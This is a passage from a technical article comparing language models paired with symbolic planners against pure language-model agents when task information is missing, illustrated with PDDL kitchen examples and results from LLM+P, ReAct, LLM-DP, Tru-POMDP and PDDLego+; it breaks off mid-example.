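# Language models paired with symbolic planners versus pure language-model agents when task information is incomplete

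## Symbolic planners, language-model agents and what can be missing from a task

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Its traditional tool is the symbolic planner, a program that searches a formal description of a task for such a sequence. The approach goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 and that was used in Shakey, an early mobile robot.

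Since about 2022, many developers have also built pure language-model agents. They describe the task in ordinary English to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text, and let it choose every action. A hybrid is any system in which a language model and a symbolic planner share the planning. Most often the model translates the English request into a formal description, and the planner searches for a plan.

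The two designs depend on information in different ways, and outside a laboratory some of that information is usually missing. A household robot may have no record of where a mug is, or only a record from yesterday. Its instructions may not say which cabinet the mug belongs in. Researchers do not yet know which design copes better with such gaps. Hybrids have done better in many published comparisons, but their lead shrinks as language models get stronger, and in one large household test from 2026 the pure agent did better.

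### One task in PDDL

Suppose a robot at a kitchen sink is told to put a mug in the left cabinet. The mug is on the countertop, and the kitchen has a left and a right cabinet, both shut. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form of such a problem: a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state.

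The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998, mainly for an international planning competition. A PDDL description has two halves. The domain file holds the kinds of object and the action rules. One rule from a domain file for the kitchen could look like this:

```
(:action put
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
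  :precondition (and (at ?p) (holding ?i) (opened ?p))
  :effect (and (in ?i ?p) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?i))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with objects. The precondition is what must be true before the robot can take the action: it is at the place, it holds the item, and the place is open. The effect is what the action changes: the item is now in the place and the hand is empty. The kitchen needs three more rules of the same form. `go` moves the robot from one place to another. `open` requires the robot to be at a place and opens it. `take` requires an empty hand and an open place with the item in it.

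The problem file holds the objects, the starting facts and the goal:

```
(:objects sink countertop left-cabinet right-cabinet - place
          mug - item)
(:init (at sink) (in mug countertop)
       (opened countertop) (hand-empty))
(:goal (in mug left-cabinet))
```

A countertop has no door, so the file records it as open with the line `(opened countertop)`. No line states that the cabinets are shut, because planners of this kind follow the closed-world assumption, under which any fact not stated in the description is treated as false. This saves an author who knows everything about the kitchen from listing everything that is not true of it.

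From the two files a planner returns:

```
(go sink countertop)
(take mug countertop)
(go countertop left-cabinet)
(open left-cabinet)
(put mug left-cabinet)
```

A symbolic planner finds a plan by search. Starting from the initial facts, it works out which actions have true preconditions, computes the state each would produce, and repeats this from the new states until it reaches one that contains the goal. Practical planners such as Fast Downward, a widely used free program, estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the promising ones first. A plan is valid if, starting from the initial state, each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the goal is true at the end. Most planners, as Liu and colleagues note, are sound and complete, meaning that every plan they return is valid and that they will find a valid plan if one exists, given enough time.

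The same domain file serves every kitchen where the same four rules hold. Only the problem file changes.

### The same task without a planner

The best-known design for a pure language-model agent is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an ordinary agent loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a set $A$, based on its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything that has happened so far. ReAct expands the set of choices to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. When the model picks something from $L$, it writes a thought, which doesn't change the environment or return an observation. The thought is only added to the context, where it can influence later choices.

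On the mug task, the agent might begin by reasoning that it has to find a mug first, and that mugs tend to be on countertops or in cabinets. It then issues the command to go to the countertop, and the environment returns a list of what is there, including the mug. The agent takes the mug and goes to the left cabinet. The next observation shows that the cabinet is closed, so the agent opens it and puts the mug inside.

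The ReAct agent takes the same five actions as the planner, but it picks each one after reading the result of the last, whereas the planner fixes all five before the robot moves. The ReAct agent has no written rule that cabinets need opening. Its model relies on its training, a few solved examples in its prompt and the latest observation. Nothing checks an action before it runs, but the agent can start without anyone having written a complete description of the kitchen.

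### Three ways to combine model and planner

In the most common hybrid, the language model writes the description. LLM+P, a system from Liu and colleagues, is the standard early example. The language model receives an English description of a problem, along with one worked example that pairs a simpler English problem with its problem file, and writes the new problem file. A symbolic planner uses this file and a domain file to search for a plan, which the model translates into English. A human expert writes the domain file once for each kind of task. A system in which the language model writes the PDDL is called a formalizer, although in LLM+P the model writes only the problem file.

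Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 in this role on seven robot-planning domains with 20 tasks each. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, LLM+P solved 90% of the tasks. When GPT-4 planned directly, with an example plan in its prompt, it produced correct plans for 30%. Without a worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain, because GPT-4 did not write usable problem files. These results are from 2023, and they are now more useful for showing how a language model and a planner can work together than for the size of the gap.

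In a second arrangement, the model proposes actions and a program checks them against the formal description. *LASP*, a survey of planning with language models (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), lists as an advantage of PDDL that a program can detect when an action's preconditions do not hold. If the model proposed putting the mug in the cabinet before opening it, the checker would reject the step.

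The language model and the planner can also take turns. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes a formal description of what it has observed so far and picks a nearby subgoal. The planner finds a short plan, the agent carries it out, and the model adds whatever came into view to the description. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues) divides the work by level of detail. A planner fixes the order of the large steps in a trip, such as booking a flight and then a hotel, and a language-model agent carries out each step by searching the available options. A monitoring program compares the outcome with the plan and starts a new round of planning when they conflict.

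### Two test worlds

Much of the research on incomplete information uses two text games. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game of household chores set in 120 rooms, with 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. It has six types of task. The mug task is of the simplest type, picking up an object and placing it somewhere. The others add a step, such as washing, heating or cooling the object first, examining it under a lamp, or finding two of the same thing. The opening text lists every piece of furniture that the agent can visit, but the agent sees what is on or in the furniture only when it arrives there or opens it. This is called partial observability, which means that an agent sees only part of the state of the world and must act to learn the rest.

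Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 134 ALFWorld games with PaLM-540B, a Google model. It completed 57% of the games on average across six versions of the prompt, and 71% with the best version. The same model completed 45% at best when it did not write out its reasoning.

Shridhar and colleagues describe each ALFWorld scene in PDDL and use Fast Downward to track the state of the game behind the text. Every ALFWorld game therefore has a complete and correct PDDL description for a formalizer to recover. Real kitchens have no such description, so ALFWorld is a rather favourable place to test a hybrid.

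Coin Collector is simpler. The agent walks through connected rooms, some behind closed doors, until it finds a coin. The version that Gong and colleagues use has between 3 and 11 rooms. The agent starts with a description of its own room only, so it doesn't know the map, the state of the doors or the position of the coin. *PDDLEGO* (2024), an earlier paper on the same game, explains that a formalizer like LLM+P cannot begin because the problem file must contain the coin's location, which the agent learns only by entering the right room. *PDDLEGO* therefore gives the planner a subgoal it can reach, which is to enter a room the agent has not visited.

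Published versions of these games differ in what information they withhold from the agent. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tell the Coin Collector agent which of nine rooms holds the coin and conceal only the connections between rooms. They also rebuild ALFWorld, with five rooms whose connections and contents the agent must discover. Scores from two papers on "Coin Collector" or "ALFWorld" may therefore come from rather different tasks.

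### Taking one thing away at a time

Both games hide facts, but a task can also lack other things. Li and colleagues list several ways real applications fall short of what classical planners require, including ambiguous goals, partly observable environments and action outcomes that aren't clearly defined. The mug task allows a finer division because it is small enough for us to remove one item and see what happens.

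Suppose nobody has recorded where the mug is, so the problem file lacks only the line `(in mug countertop)`. Under the closed-world assumption, the mug is then nowhere. The precondition of `take` is false in every place, and the planner exhausts its search and returns no plan. It cannot plan to look for the mug either, since none of the four rules has gaining information as an effect. Gong and colleagues describe how methods built on the closed-world assumption generally fail when the agent sees only parts of the world and cannot list every object and relation in advance. A ReAct agent can instead visit the countertop, read what is there, and try the next likely spot if the mug is absent. Yao and colleagues considered ALFWorld a good fit for language models because a model's general knowledge includes where household things tend to be.

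A fact in the problem file can also be out of date. Suppose that after the robot last looked, someone washed the mug and put it away in the right cabinet. The file still contains `(in mug countertop)`, so the planner returns the same five actions as before, without warning. The robot fails at the second action, when it reaches for a mug that is gone. Something outside the planner then has to notice the failure, delete the old fact and call the planner again. The task is now the same as the previous one, with the mug's location unknown. A ReAct agent with the same old record in its prompt would also go to the countertop first, but there it reads a list of objects that doesn't include the mug and can change course at once, though it may not. Yao and colleagues show an agent that acts without generating thoughts and keeps trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink basin that doesn't contain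 one. They also found that on question-answering tasks, ReAct itself sometimes got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

If the instruction is only "put the mug in the cabinet", the missing information has to come from the user, and searching the kitchen will not supply it. A formalizer still has to write a goal, which can name the left cabinet, name the right one, or accept either. The planner will return a valid plan for any of these, and the plan will not show that the formalizer made a choice. A ReAct agent can ask the user if its designers gave it an action for asking, which ALFWorld does not include. Otherwise it guesses too. Daneshi and colleagues present this gap-filling as an advantage because a language model can often infer a flight time or carrier from the context and from what it has on record about the traveller, but it helps only when the inference is right.

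An action rule can be incomplete. If the author of the domain file forgets the condition `(opened ?p)` in the rule for `put`, the planner returns a plan of four actions in which the robot never opens the cabinet. The plan is valid according to the domain file, but it fails when the robot tries to put the mug in the closed cabinet. If the author instead keeps the condition but leaves out the whole rule for `open`, no action can open anything and the planner returns no plan. A ReAct agent has no rule file. When it reaches the cabinet, it reads that the cabinet is closed, and it can open it because the language model's training text contains enough examples involving cabinets. Less familiar rules are harder, and the agent then relies heavily on the error message. ALFWorld answers a failed action with "Nothing happens", which gives no hint of the cause. Gong and colleagues' hybrid has a similar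 weakness, because its repair process needs messages that name the obstacle, such as a closed door.

Last, there may be no mug in the house. The task is then infeasible, meaning that no available sequence of actions can complete it. If the problem file does not declare a mug, the goal refers to an unknown object and the planner rejects the file. If the file declares a mug but gives it no location, the planner returns no plan, just as it did when the mug was in a place nobody had recorded. That result is correct only when there is no mug, and the planner offers no way to tell the two cases apart. A ReAct agent will search, but there may always be another place to look, and its loop has no rule for when to give up apart from any step limit the designers impose. The agent may also use a cup instead.

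### Ambiguous requests and unseen tasks

Information is missing when the task gives no value for it, and ambiguous when the words given fit more than one reading. Winikoff's *LLM-Symbolic Systems* has an example of each, though it groups both as under-specified. Winikoff described a search-and-rescue drone and its priorities to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, and asked what the drone should do in various situations. In one, a controller ordered a top-priority delivery to a kind of recipient that the instructions didn't mention. The priority list didn't cover such an order, so a rule was missing. Both models recommended making the delivery, but only Claude pointed out the gap and asked for clarification. In another situation, the battery was half full. The instructions put charging a low battery first but didn't define "low", which left the word ambiguous.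 Both models treated half full as not low, which Winikoff finds reasonable, although he adds that half a charge might not be enough for a distant delivery.

In a hybrid, translating a task into PDDL removes its ambiguity. PDDL can express "low" only as a fact that is true or false, or as a comparison with a number. Whoever writes the file, human or model, must pick one meaning before the planner starts, and the file does not record the others.

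"Unseen task" also has more than one meaning, and claims about robustness often conflate them. It can mean a new instance, such as a familiar chore in an unfamiliar kitchen. It can mean a new combination of known actions, as when an agent that has seen examples of heating a mug and of putting a mug away must now do both. Or it can mean a new domain, in which the action rules are new.

ALFWorld's "unseen" games are new instances of the same six task types, which Shridhar and colleagues set in rooms that do not occur in training, with different furniture and layouts. Yao and colleagues' prompts for ReAct contained two solved games of the type being tested. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in ALFWorld to this close resemblance, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could undermine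 that success. The models tested are now old. Still, a good score on the unseen games is evidence that an agent can handle new rooms, but little evidence that it can handle new combinations or new rules.

A symbolic planner handles the three kinds of novelty differently. It needs a new problem file for a new instance but nothing further for a new combination of actions, because its search already combines actions. Unfamiliar names do not affect it either. Li and colleagues describe PlanBench, a set of planning tests with versions that replace the names of actions and objects with misleading ones, and note that a standard planner would produce identical results on them. A new domain, however, requires a new domain file. LLM+P assumes that a human expert has already written this file, so its results do not show how well it would handle a new domain. Gong and colleagues have the language model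 write both files, which removes the need for an expert but gives the model many more chances to get a rule wrong.

### The argument from soundness

The usual case for hybrids can be put as a short argument:

1. The planner returns only plans that are valid in its description (the soundness premise).
2. The description matches the world (the matching premise).
3. So the plan works in the world.

The soundness premise is very secure, because a planner that checks preconditions at every step of its search cannot return a plan that violates one unless the planner has a bug. But the guarantee covers only the task as described in the file the planner reads. Huang and colleagues include this qualification in their definition of a formalizer, where the plan is sound "with respect to" the description that the language model wrote.

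Missing information can break the premise that the description matches the world, and the kitchen cases show two ways this happens. An outdated fact or a forgotten precondition produces a plan that is valid under the description but fails in the kitchen. A missing starting fact usually leaves the planner with no plan at all, even if one would work in the kitchen. This is a failure of completeness, the guarantee that the planner will find a plan if one exists, which also holds only relative to the description. The second kind of failure is safer because a robot without a plan stands still.

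However, a missing fact can do the same damage as an outdated one when a rule requires that fact to be false. For instance, a rule may require that a shelf is not full. If the shelf is full but nobody has recorded this, the planner treats it as not full under the closed-world assumption and returns a plan that will fail. The description must also match what the user wants. If the request doesn't specify which cabinet to use, the description may be right about every object in the kitchen and still contain the wrong goal.

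In a hybrid system, the description given to the planner does not have to match the world perfectly. It only has to be right about the facts the plan depends on, so an error about the bathroom will not spoil a plan for the kitchen. This is why rough descriptions often lead to working plans, but nobody knows beforehand which facts a plan will depend on.

The matching premise can fail even when the task description is complete, so incomplete information adds a further source of error. In Liu and colleagues, GPT-4's first attempt at a problem file left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table, which the English text had stated, and included an invented predicate. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files of this sort. In Floortile, a domain about robots painting a floor, the files left the tiles disconnected, and LLM+P solved none of the 20 tasks, although each came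 with a full English description.

This is not an argument for pure agents, which have no such guarantee at all. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine language models complete PDDL domain and problem files for 93 problems in five domains. The best two, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, with ten minutes per problem, failed on two. Models from 2024 and early 2025 are far behind those of late 2026, so the size of that gap is out of date. More important for the argument, Goebel and Zips judged the plans against the same PDDL files, so the matching premise was true by construction. Results of this kind support the soundness premise but don't show what happens when the matching premise is false.

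### Older methods for planning under uncertainty

Planning researchers worked on incomplete information long before language models, using methods that don't assume the starting state is known. Conformant planning looks for one fixed sequence of actions that succeeds from every possible starting state without any observation. If the left cabinet may or may not be open, a conformant plan includes `open` anyway, since opening an open cabinet does no harm. Contingent planning allows observations, so its plans can branch. For example, the agent looks on the countertop, takes the mug if it is there, and otherwise opens the right cabinet. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds probabilities. The agent keeps a belief, which is a record of how likely each possible state is, updates it after each observation, and weighs the effort of looking somewhere against the chance of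 finding the mug there.

All of these can represent a mug in an unknown place, which ordinary PDDL planning cannot. But as Huang and colleagues point out, they require someone to write a complete specification by hand. For the kitchen, it would list every place the mug could be and what the robot would observe in each. A POMDP also needs the probabilities. So these methods cover uncertainty only about facts that the writer of the specification thought of. If the writer forgot a precondition or left out an object, they fail just as a classical planner does. The search is also much harder. Daneshi and colleagues doubt that planners for partial observability would scale to the problems they want to solve, and add that the free-form replies of language-model agents do not fit the fixed observation models such planners use. In some recent hybrids, the language model supplies the possibilities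 by sampling worlds that fit what the agent has seen.

### Level and drop

A paper may call one agent more robust than another because it scores higher with incomplete information or because its score falls less when information is removed. If an agent solves a share $S_{\text{full}}$ of tasks with complete information and a share $S_{\text{part}}$ of the same tasks with some information removed, its level is $S_{\text{part}}$ and its drop is $S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{part}}$.

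An agent's success rate with incomplete information and its drop from the rate with complete information can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a hybrid solves 90% of tasks with complete information and 60% without it, while a pure agent goes from 50% to 45%. The hybrid still solves more tasks when information is missing, but its success rate drops more. Someone choosing a robot needs the success rate, while someone asking whether planners are especially sensitive to missing facts needs both measures, because an agent that fails every task has a drop of zero.

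Measuring how much an agent's score drops when information is missing requires matched pairs of tasks, which most tests lack. The Coin Collector set of Huang and colleagues has 100 problems, each in one version that lists every connection between rooms and another that lists none. Their ALFWorld set exists only in a partly observable version, so it can show how well an agent scores with information missing but not how much the score drops. In Coin Collector, each agent gets a single planning attempt with full information, but one more attempt than there are hidden connections when the map is hidden. The drop in score between the two versions would therefore understate the harm from hiding the map, because the extra attempts would offset some of it.

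## Guessing hidden facts by sampling possible worlds

A classical planner returns no plan for a mug whose location is missing from the problem file, but it can return one if the file gives any location, even a wrong one. Several hybrids therefore have the language model guess the missing facts. The planner treats the guesses as true, and the agent corrects them as it sees more of the house. *Dynamic Planning with a LLM* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2023) presents an early, simple version called LLM-DP and tests it in ALFWorld.

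### How LLM-DP works

LLM-DP stores known facts in $W$ and beliefs, which may be true or false, in $B$. At the start of a game, $W$ contains the pieces of furniture and their fixed properties, such as which ones have doors. For a mug the agent has not seen, $B$ contains one candidate belief for every place in the house, such as that the mug is on the countertop or in the left cabinet.

The agent then works through a loop:

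1. The language model reads the instruction, the predicates of the domain file and three solved examples, and writes the goal in PDDL. It does this once per game.
2. The model reads $W$ and the list of places where the mug might be, and fills in a location. LLM-DP collects three such guesses, each of which completes a possible world.
3. A program turns each possible world into a problem file, and a symbolic planner finds a plan for each file.
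4. The agent picks the shortest of the three plans and carries out only its first action.
5. The program updates both records with the effects listed in the domain file and with whatever the agent now sees. If the mug is on the countertop, it cannot be anywhere else. If it is not there, the countertop drops out of $B$. The agent then returns to the second step.

The planner needs no modification because each file gives the mug a definite location, which satisfies the closed-world assumption. The agent's uncertainty appears only in the differences between the three files.

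Dagan and colleagues assume that the agent has a domain file with the correct action rules, that its observations are perfect, that nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it, and that valid actions always succeed. The main gap left in the mug task is then the missing starting fact. Facts cannot become outdated if nobody else moves anything, and LLM-DP has no way to record a doubt about a rule. The update step also depends on these assumptions. When the countertop looks empty, the robot can rule it out for good only if it sees everything there and nobody puts a mug there later.

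### The 2023 results

Both LLM-DP and the ReAct agent that Dagan and colleagues ran for comparison used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

| Agent | Games completed | Actions per game | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-DP | 96% | 13.16 | 633,000 |
| LLM-DP with random guesses | 96% | 15.02 | 67,000 |
| ReAct, new run | 54% | 18.69 | 9.16 million |
| ReAct, published result | 64% | – | – |

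(The paper's text gives 53% for the new ReAct run.) The published result comes from a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which is presumably why it matches neither PaLM-540B score in the original ReAct paper.

These scores are dated, but the comparison with random guesses is still useful. When a random generator, instead of the language model, chose the mug's location, the agent completed just as many games, with identical scores on four of the six task types. The language model's guesses, based on where household objects are usually found, saved about two actions per game, but they used more than nine times as many tokens and did not reduce the total number of failures.

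This follows from the assumptions that the agent knows every place the mug could be and that each look permanently eliminates a place. Any search order therefore finds the mug if the game allows enough steps. The main remaining source of failure is the goal. The model wrote an executable goal in 97% of games, so the success rate could not rise much above 96%. In one of the failures, the task was to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and the model wrote a goal that required the mug to be a "receptacle". A mug is a receptacle in ordinary English, but LLM-DP's domain file uses the word only for fixed furniture, so no plan could reach the goal.

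Using only the language model's guesses, LLM-DP completed 92% of games, slightly fewer than with random guesses. Sometimes all three guessed worlds already satisfy the goal, which leaves the planner with nothing to do. LLM-DP normally falls back on random worlds when this happens. Dagan and colleagues found that the language model produces goal-satisfying worlds more often than the random generator does. This is probably because tidying tasks tend to involve putting things where they belong, and a model that knows where mugs belong will guess that the mug is already there.

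Another reason the gap between LLM-DP and ReAct is hard to interpret is that ReAct received no domain file and had to infer the rules from the two solved games in its prompt. ReAct also had problems unrelated to planning. gpt-3.5-turbo often got stuck in loops of apologising, and Dagan and colleagues had to correct its prepositions before ALFWorld would accept its commands. The 42-point gap therefore combines the effects of using a planner, knowing the rules and the quirks of one chat model. A fair test would at least give both agents the same rules.

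### What a guess is worth

Good guesses can save steps without changing the success rate. For example, suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten closed containers. Opening them in any order takes 5.5 inspections on average, counting the one that finds the mug.

Now suppose a language model names one container, the robot opens it first, and the mug is really there with probability $p$. If it isn't, nine equally likely containers remain, which take another 5 inspections on average. The expected number is

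$$E = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(1+5) = 6 - 5p.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the search takes 3.0 inspections on average. With $p = 0.05$, which is worse than chance, it takes 5.75. Compared with having no guess, a guess that is never right adds only half an inspection, while one that is always right saves 4.5. The guess shortens the search whenever the mug is in the guessed place more than one time in ten, regardless of how confident the model is.

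Guesses from more recent models seem to help more than LLM-DP's did. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) tested searches for objects in simulated homes. A robot that always tried the nearest container had a search cost of 354. When a language model chose the next container, the search cost fell to 275 with a GPT-5 model (22% lower) and 233 with Gemini 2.5 Flash (34% lower). LLM-DP's guesses shortened games by 12% compared with random ones, but the two comparisons use different measures and baselines.

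Wrong guesses do little harm in these tests because the robot can shut the cabinet and try another. Suppose instead that a robot is baking and has two jars, one of sugar and one of salt, with labels on the underside. The model guesses that the left jar holds the sugar, and such guesses are right 90% of the time. Turning the jar over to check takes one step, while pouring salt into the batter means starting again, which takes 30 steps. Pouring without checking adds an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 steps, more than the one step needed to check, so the robot should look at the label.

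LLM-DP would never read the label first. The contents of the jar are fixed in each of its guessed worlds, so reading the label would add a step without any benefit, and the shortest plan omits it. Sampling three guesses would not reliably reveal the uncertainty either. If each guess independently has a 0.9 probability of being the left jar, all three will be the left jar 73% of the time. This weakness doesn't show up in ALFWorld because the agent finds out whether the mug is in a location by going there to take it.

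### Putting the check into the plan

One remedy is to look for a plan that works in several possible worlds at once, much as conformant planning does. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a household robot task in which a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet. A baseline that assumed a single state reached for the bowl immediately and failed when it was in the cabinet. The system with weighted hypotheses opened the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside. On simple tasks, its first plan was valid 66.7% of the time.

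*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, presents HUME, a system that gives the planner explicit checking actions. The language model writes each guess as a hypothesis, for example that there may be a plate in the fridge, and adds the condition for testing it, in this case that the robot is standing at the open fridge. The planner receives the guessed plate and a new action that verifies it, so the resulting plan includes the check. HUME could therefore plan to read the label on the jar. However, it plans only for the check succeeding, and plans again if the check fails. Each hypothesis is true, false or unknown, with no probability attached, so HUME can't compare a likely hiding place with an unlikely one that is closer.

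### Tru-POMDP's weighted worlds

*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) attaches probabilities to the guesses and searches for actions that do well across all of them. It uses a POMDP in place of PDDL, and a language model proposes the possible states that a person would otherwise have to list.

The robot must rearrange objects in a kitchen in response to a vague request such as "prepare the kitchen for a party". It can move, open, pick and place. It sees everything in open areas and nothing in closed ones. Each possible world in its belief includes a goal and the locations of hidden objects, so the robot can be unsure of both what the user wants and where things are.

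The language model builds these worlds in three levels, which Tang and colleagues call a tree of hypotheses. It first proposes up to three sets of objects that might satisfy the request, each with a confidence score. For each set, it chooses where the objects should go. Then, for every object out of sight, it proposes up to three closed places where the object might be, each with a score. Each path through the tree gives one possible world, weighted by the product of the scores along the path.

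Say the request is to put some snacks on the counter. The model gives chips 0.7 and apples 0.3, and it thinks that the chips are in the pantry cabinet (0.6) or the upper cabinet (0.4) and the apples in the fridge (0.8) or a drawer (0.2). The belief is then:

| Goal | Hidden in | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on counter | Pantry cabinet | 0.42 |
| Chips on counter | Upper cabinet | 0.28 |
| Apples on counter | Fridge | 0.24 |
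| Apples on counter | Drawer | 0.06 |

If the robot opens the pantry cabinet and finds no chips, the program deletes the first row. The remaining rows hold 0.58 of the weight and, rescaled to sum to one, become 0.48, 0.41 and 0.10. The combined weight on apples rises from 0.30 to 0.52, although the lack of chips in the cabinet is no evidence about what the user wants. The weight rises because the worlds with apples don't specify where chips are, so finding no chips can't rule them out. This may do little harm, as apples are a sensible second choice if the chips can't be found.

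When an observation leaves less than 0.3 of the weight, the program asks the language model for new worlds that fit everything the robot has done and seen. It combines the old and new beliefs as

$$b' = b_{\text{kept}} + (1 - w_{\text{kept}})\,b_{\text{new}},$$

where $w_{\text{kept}}$ is the surviving weight. If 0.25 survives, the new worlds share the other 0.75. This step matters because the model may have left the true location out of its first list. Deleting wrong answers can never add a right one.

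Tru-POMDP chooses an action by simulating what could happen after each candidate. Opening the pantry cabinet leads to one future in which the chips are there and another in which they aren't, and the search continues from each with the belief the robot would then hold. Each action carries a penalty that grows with distance, and completing the task earns a reward. The program picks the action with the best expected total, carries it out and starts again. In the snack example, LLM-DP would choose the drawer if that world came up among its samples and had the shortest plan, even though its weight is only 0.06. Tru-POMDP goes there first only if the drawer is close enough to justify the trip for a 6% chance.

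The search simulates many futures, so calling a language model inside it would be slow. Tang and colleagues avoid this by having OpenAI's o1 write in advance a short program that picks a reasonable next action. The search uses this program to estimate how each future would end. An earlier system, LLM-MCTS, calls the model during the search, and it exceeded their ten-minute limit on every task.

### How Tru-POMDP performed

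Tang and colleagues ran 300 tasks using GPT-4.1 in five simulated kitchens, each with up to 29 closed storage spaces. The easy tasks required moving two objects and the hardest between four and eight. Tru-POMDP had a higher success rate than every other agent tested and used the fewest tokens. On tasks with three or more unknown objects, ReAct succeeded less than 20% of the time. With a fuller prompt that explained the object types, actions and goal format, ReAct's success rate rose to around 40%.

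A better task description roughly doubled ReAct's score without any planner, which strengthens the suspicion that the missing domain file hurt ReAct in the LLM-DP comparison. Even with the fuller prompt, ReAct may have had less information than Tru-POMDP. Tru-POMDP's language model received a list of objects that a human had confirmed were already in the right place and a list of goals that had failed. The fuller ReAct prompt mentions neither list. It tells the agent that if it is still being asked to complete the task, it hasn't finished and should try something else.

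The tests in which Tang and colleagues removed one part of Tru-POMDP are better evidence, since the language model and the tasks stayed the same:

- With only the single most likely world, performance dropped substantially, and the agent could not recover when that world was wrong.
- With a flat list of worlds from one query in place of the three-level tree, it did worse still. Several poor guesses were less useful than one good one.
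- With the weighted worlds intact but the language model choosing the action, rewards and success rates were the lowest of all the versions.

The last of these is the strongest support for a planner in this setting, because GPT-4.1 was given the same kind of belief and still chose worse actions than the search did. A stronger model might choose actions at least as good as the search's.

The tasks also suited an agent that relies on guesses, because GPT-4o chose where to hide the relevant objects and GPT-4.1, from the same company, had to guess where they were. In terms of the container example, $p$ was probably higher than it would be in a real kitchen, where people leave scissors in odd drawers. ReAct could draw on the same knowledge, so this doesn't explain its low score, but it makes the results weaker evidence about less predictable homes. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under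 Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later household test in which an adapted Tru-POMDP succeeded in 33% of episodes and ReAct in 45%.

### What each system remembers

LLM-DP records which places it has ruled out but not how likely the others are, so it has to guess again in every round. That is enough in ALFWorld, where the true location is always among the candidates. Tru-POMDP keeps its weighted worlds from one step to the next and calls the language model only when too few of them remain. When Tang and colleagues changed Tru-POMDP to generate a new belief at every step, which is closer to LLM-DP's method, it did markedly worse on the hard tasks and planning took up to three times as long.

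LLM-DP translates the instruction into a goal once, and nothing the agent sees afterwards can correct a bad translation. Tru-POMDP instead keeps several competing goals and can drop a wrong one, but only if someone tells it that the goal is wrong.

Neither system can represent uncertainty about its action rules, and both assume that objects stay put. If someone moves the mug into a cabinet the robot has already searched, LLM-DP will have ruled out that cabinet, and Tru-POMDP will have deleted the corresponding world and would need the language model to propose it again. Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) object in *Grounded in Imagination* that Tru-POMDP's updates depend on a hand-written model of states, observations and changes, which someone must rewrite for every kind of rule or actor its designers didn't foresee. Their system, BeliefAct, has the language model write the questions, estimate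 the probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. This covers more kinds of uncertainty, but no fixed rule guarantees that the revisions are consistent.

A pure language-model agent can also keep an explicit record. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) stores what the agent has observed as a graph of short facts, such as which object is in which place, and removes outdated facts. The model normally acts much like a ReAct agent, but uses the relevant facts instead of the full history. If a separate check repeatedly rejects its proposed action, the model simulates several possible futures, keeps those that seem to make progress and takes the first action of one of them. With GPT-5, NeSyFS completed 93.6% of ALFWorld games, compared with 78.2% for ReAct. The check and the simulated futures account for some of that gain, but Xu and Fekri found that the graph also helped by itself. Some of the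 advantage of LLM-DP and Tru-POMDP over ReAct may also come from keeping an orderly record, which does not require a symbolic planner.

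## Planning only from observed facts, or assuming the rest

If a formalizer doesn't know where the mug is, it can avoid guessing by planning towards a nearby subgoal, such as opening the closest cabinet, and updating its files once the agent has looked inside. PDDLego, the system in *PDDLEGO*, does this, but a person has to write the domain file and the fallback goals for each game. In PDDLego+, which Gong and colleagues released in 2025 and published in July 2026, the language model writes the domain and problem files and chooses the goals.

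### How PDDLego+ works

Gong and colleagues give the model the name of each action and the kinds of object it applies to, but not its preconditions or effects. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the latest observation and writes a domain file and a problem file. The goal is something the agent should be able to reach now, usually a place it has not visited.
2. The planner searches for a plan. If it reports an error or finds no plan, the model reads the message and revises both files, up to five times. This is the inner repair loop.
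3. The agent carries out the whole plan. If the game rejects an action, the program undoes the actions already taken and the model revises both files using the game's error message, again up to five times. This is the outer repair loop.
4. If the plan succeeds, the model extends the files with whatever came into view and sets a new goal.

The inner loop catches mistakes in the files, such as a missing bracket or a goal that no action can reach. Only the outer loop can catch a false statement about the house, and only if the statement makes an action fail.

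One of the published Coin Collector games, run with o3-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025), shows both a bad rule and a bad fact. The agent started in a kitchen with closed doors to the south and west, and the model wrote a rule for `move` that required an open door between the two rooms. The rule worked in the kitchen, where the agent opened the south door and walked into a backyard.

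The backyard had a driveway to the south, with no door in between. The model's rule had no way to express an open passage, so it made up a door:

```
(:init (at backyard)
       (door-closed backyard driveway south) ...)
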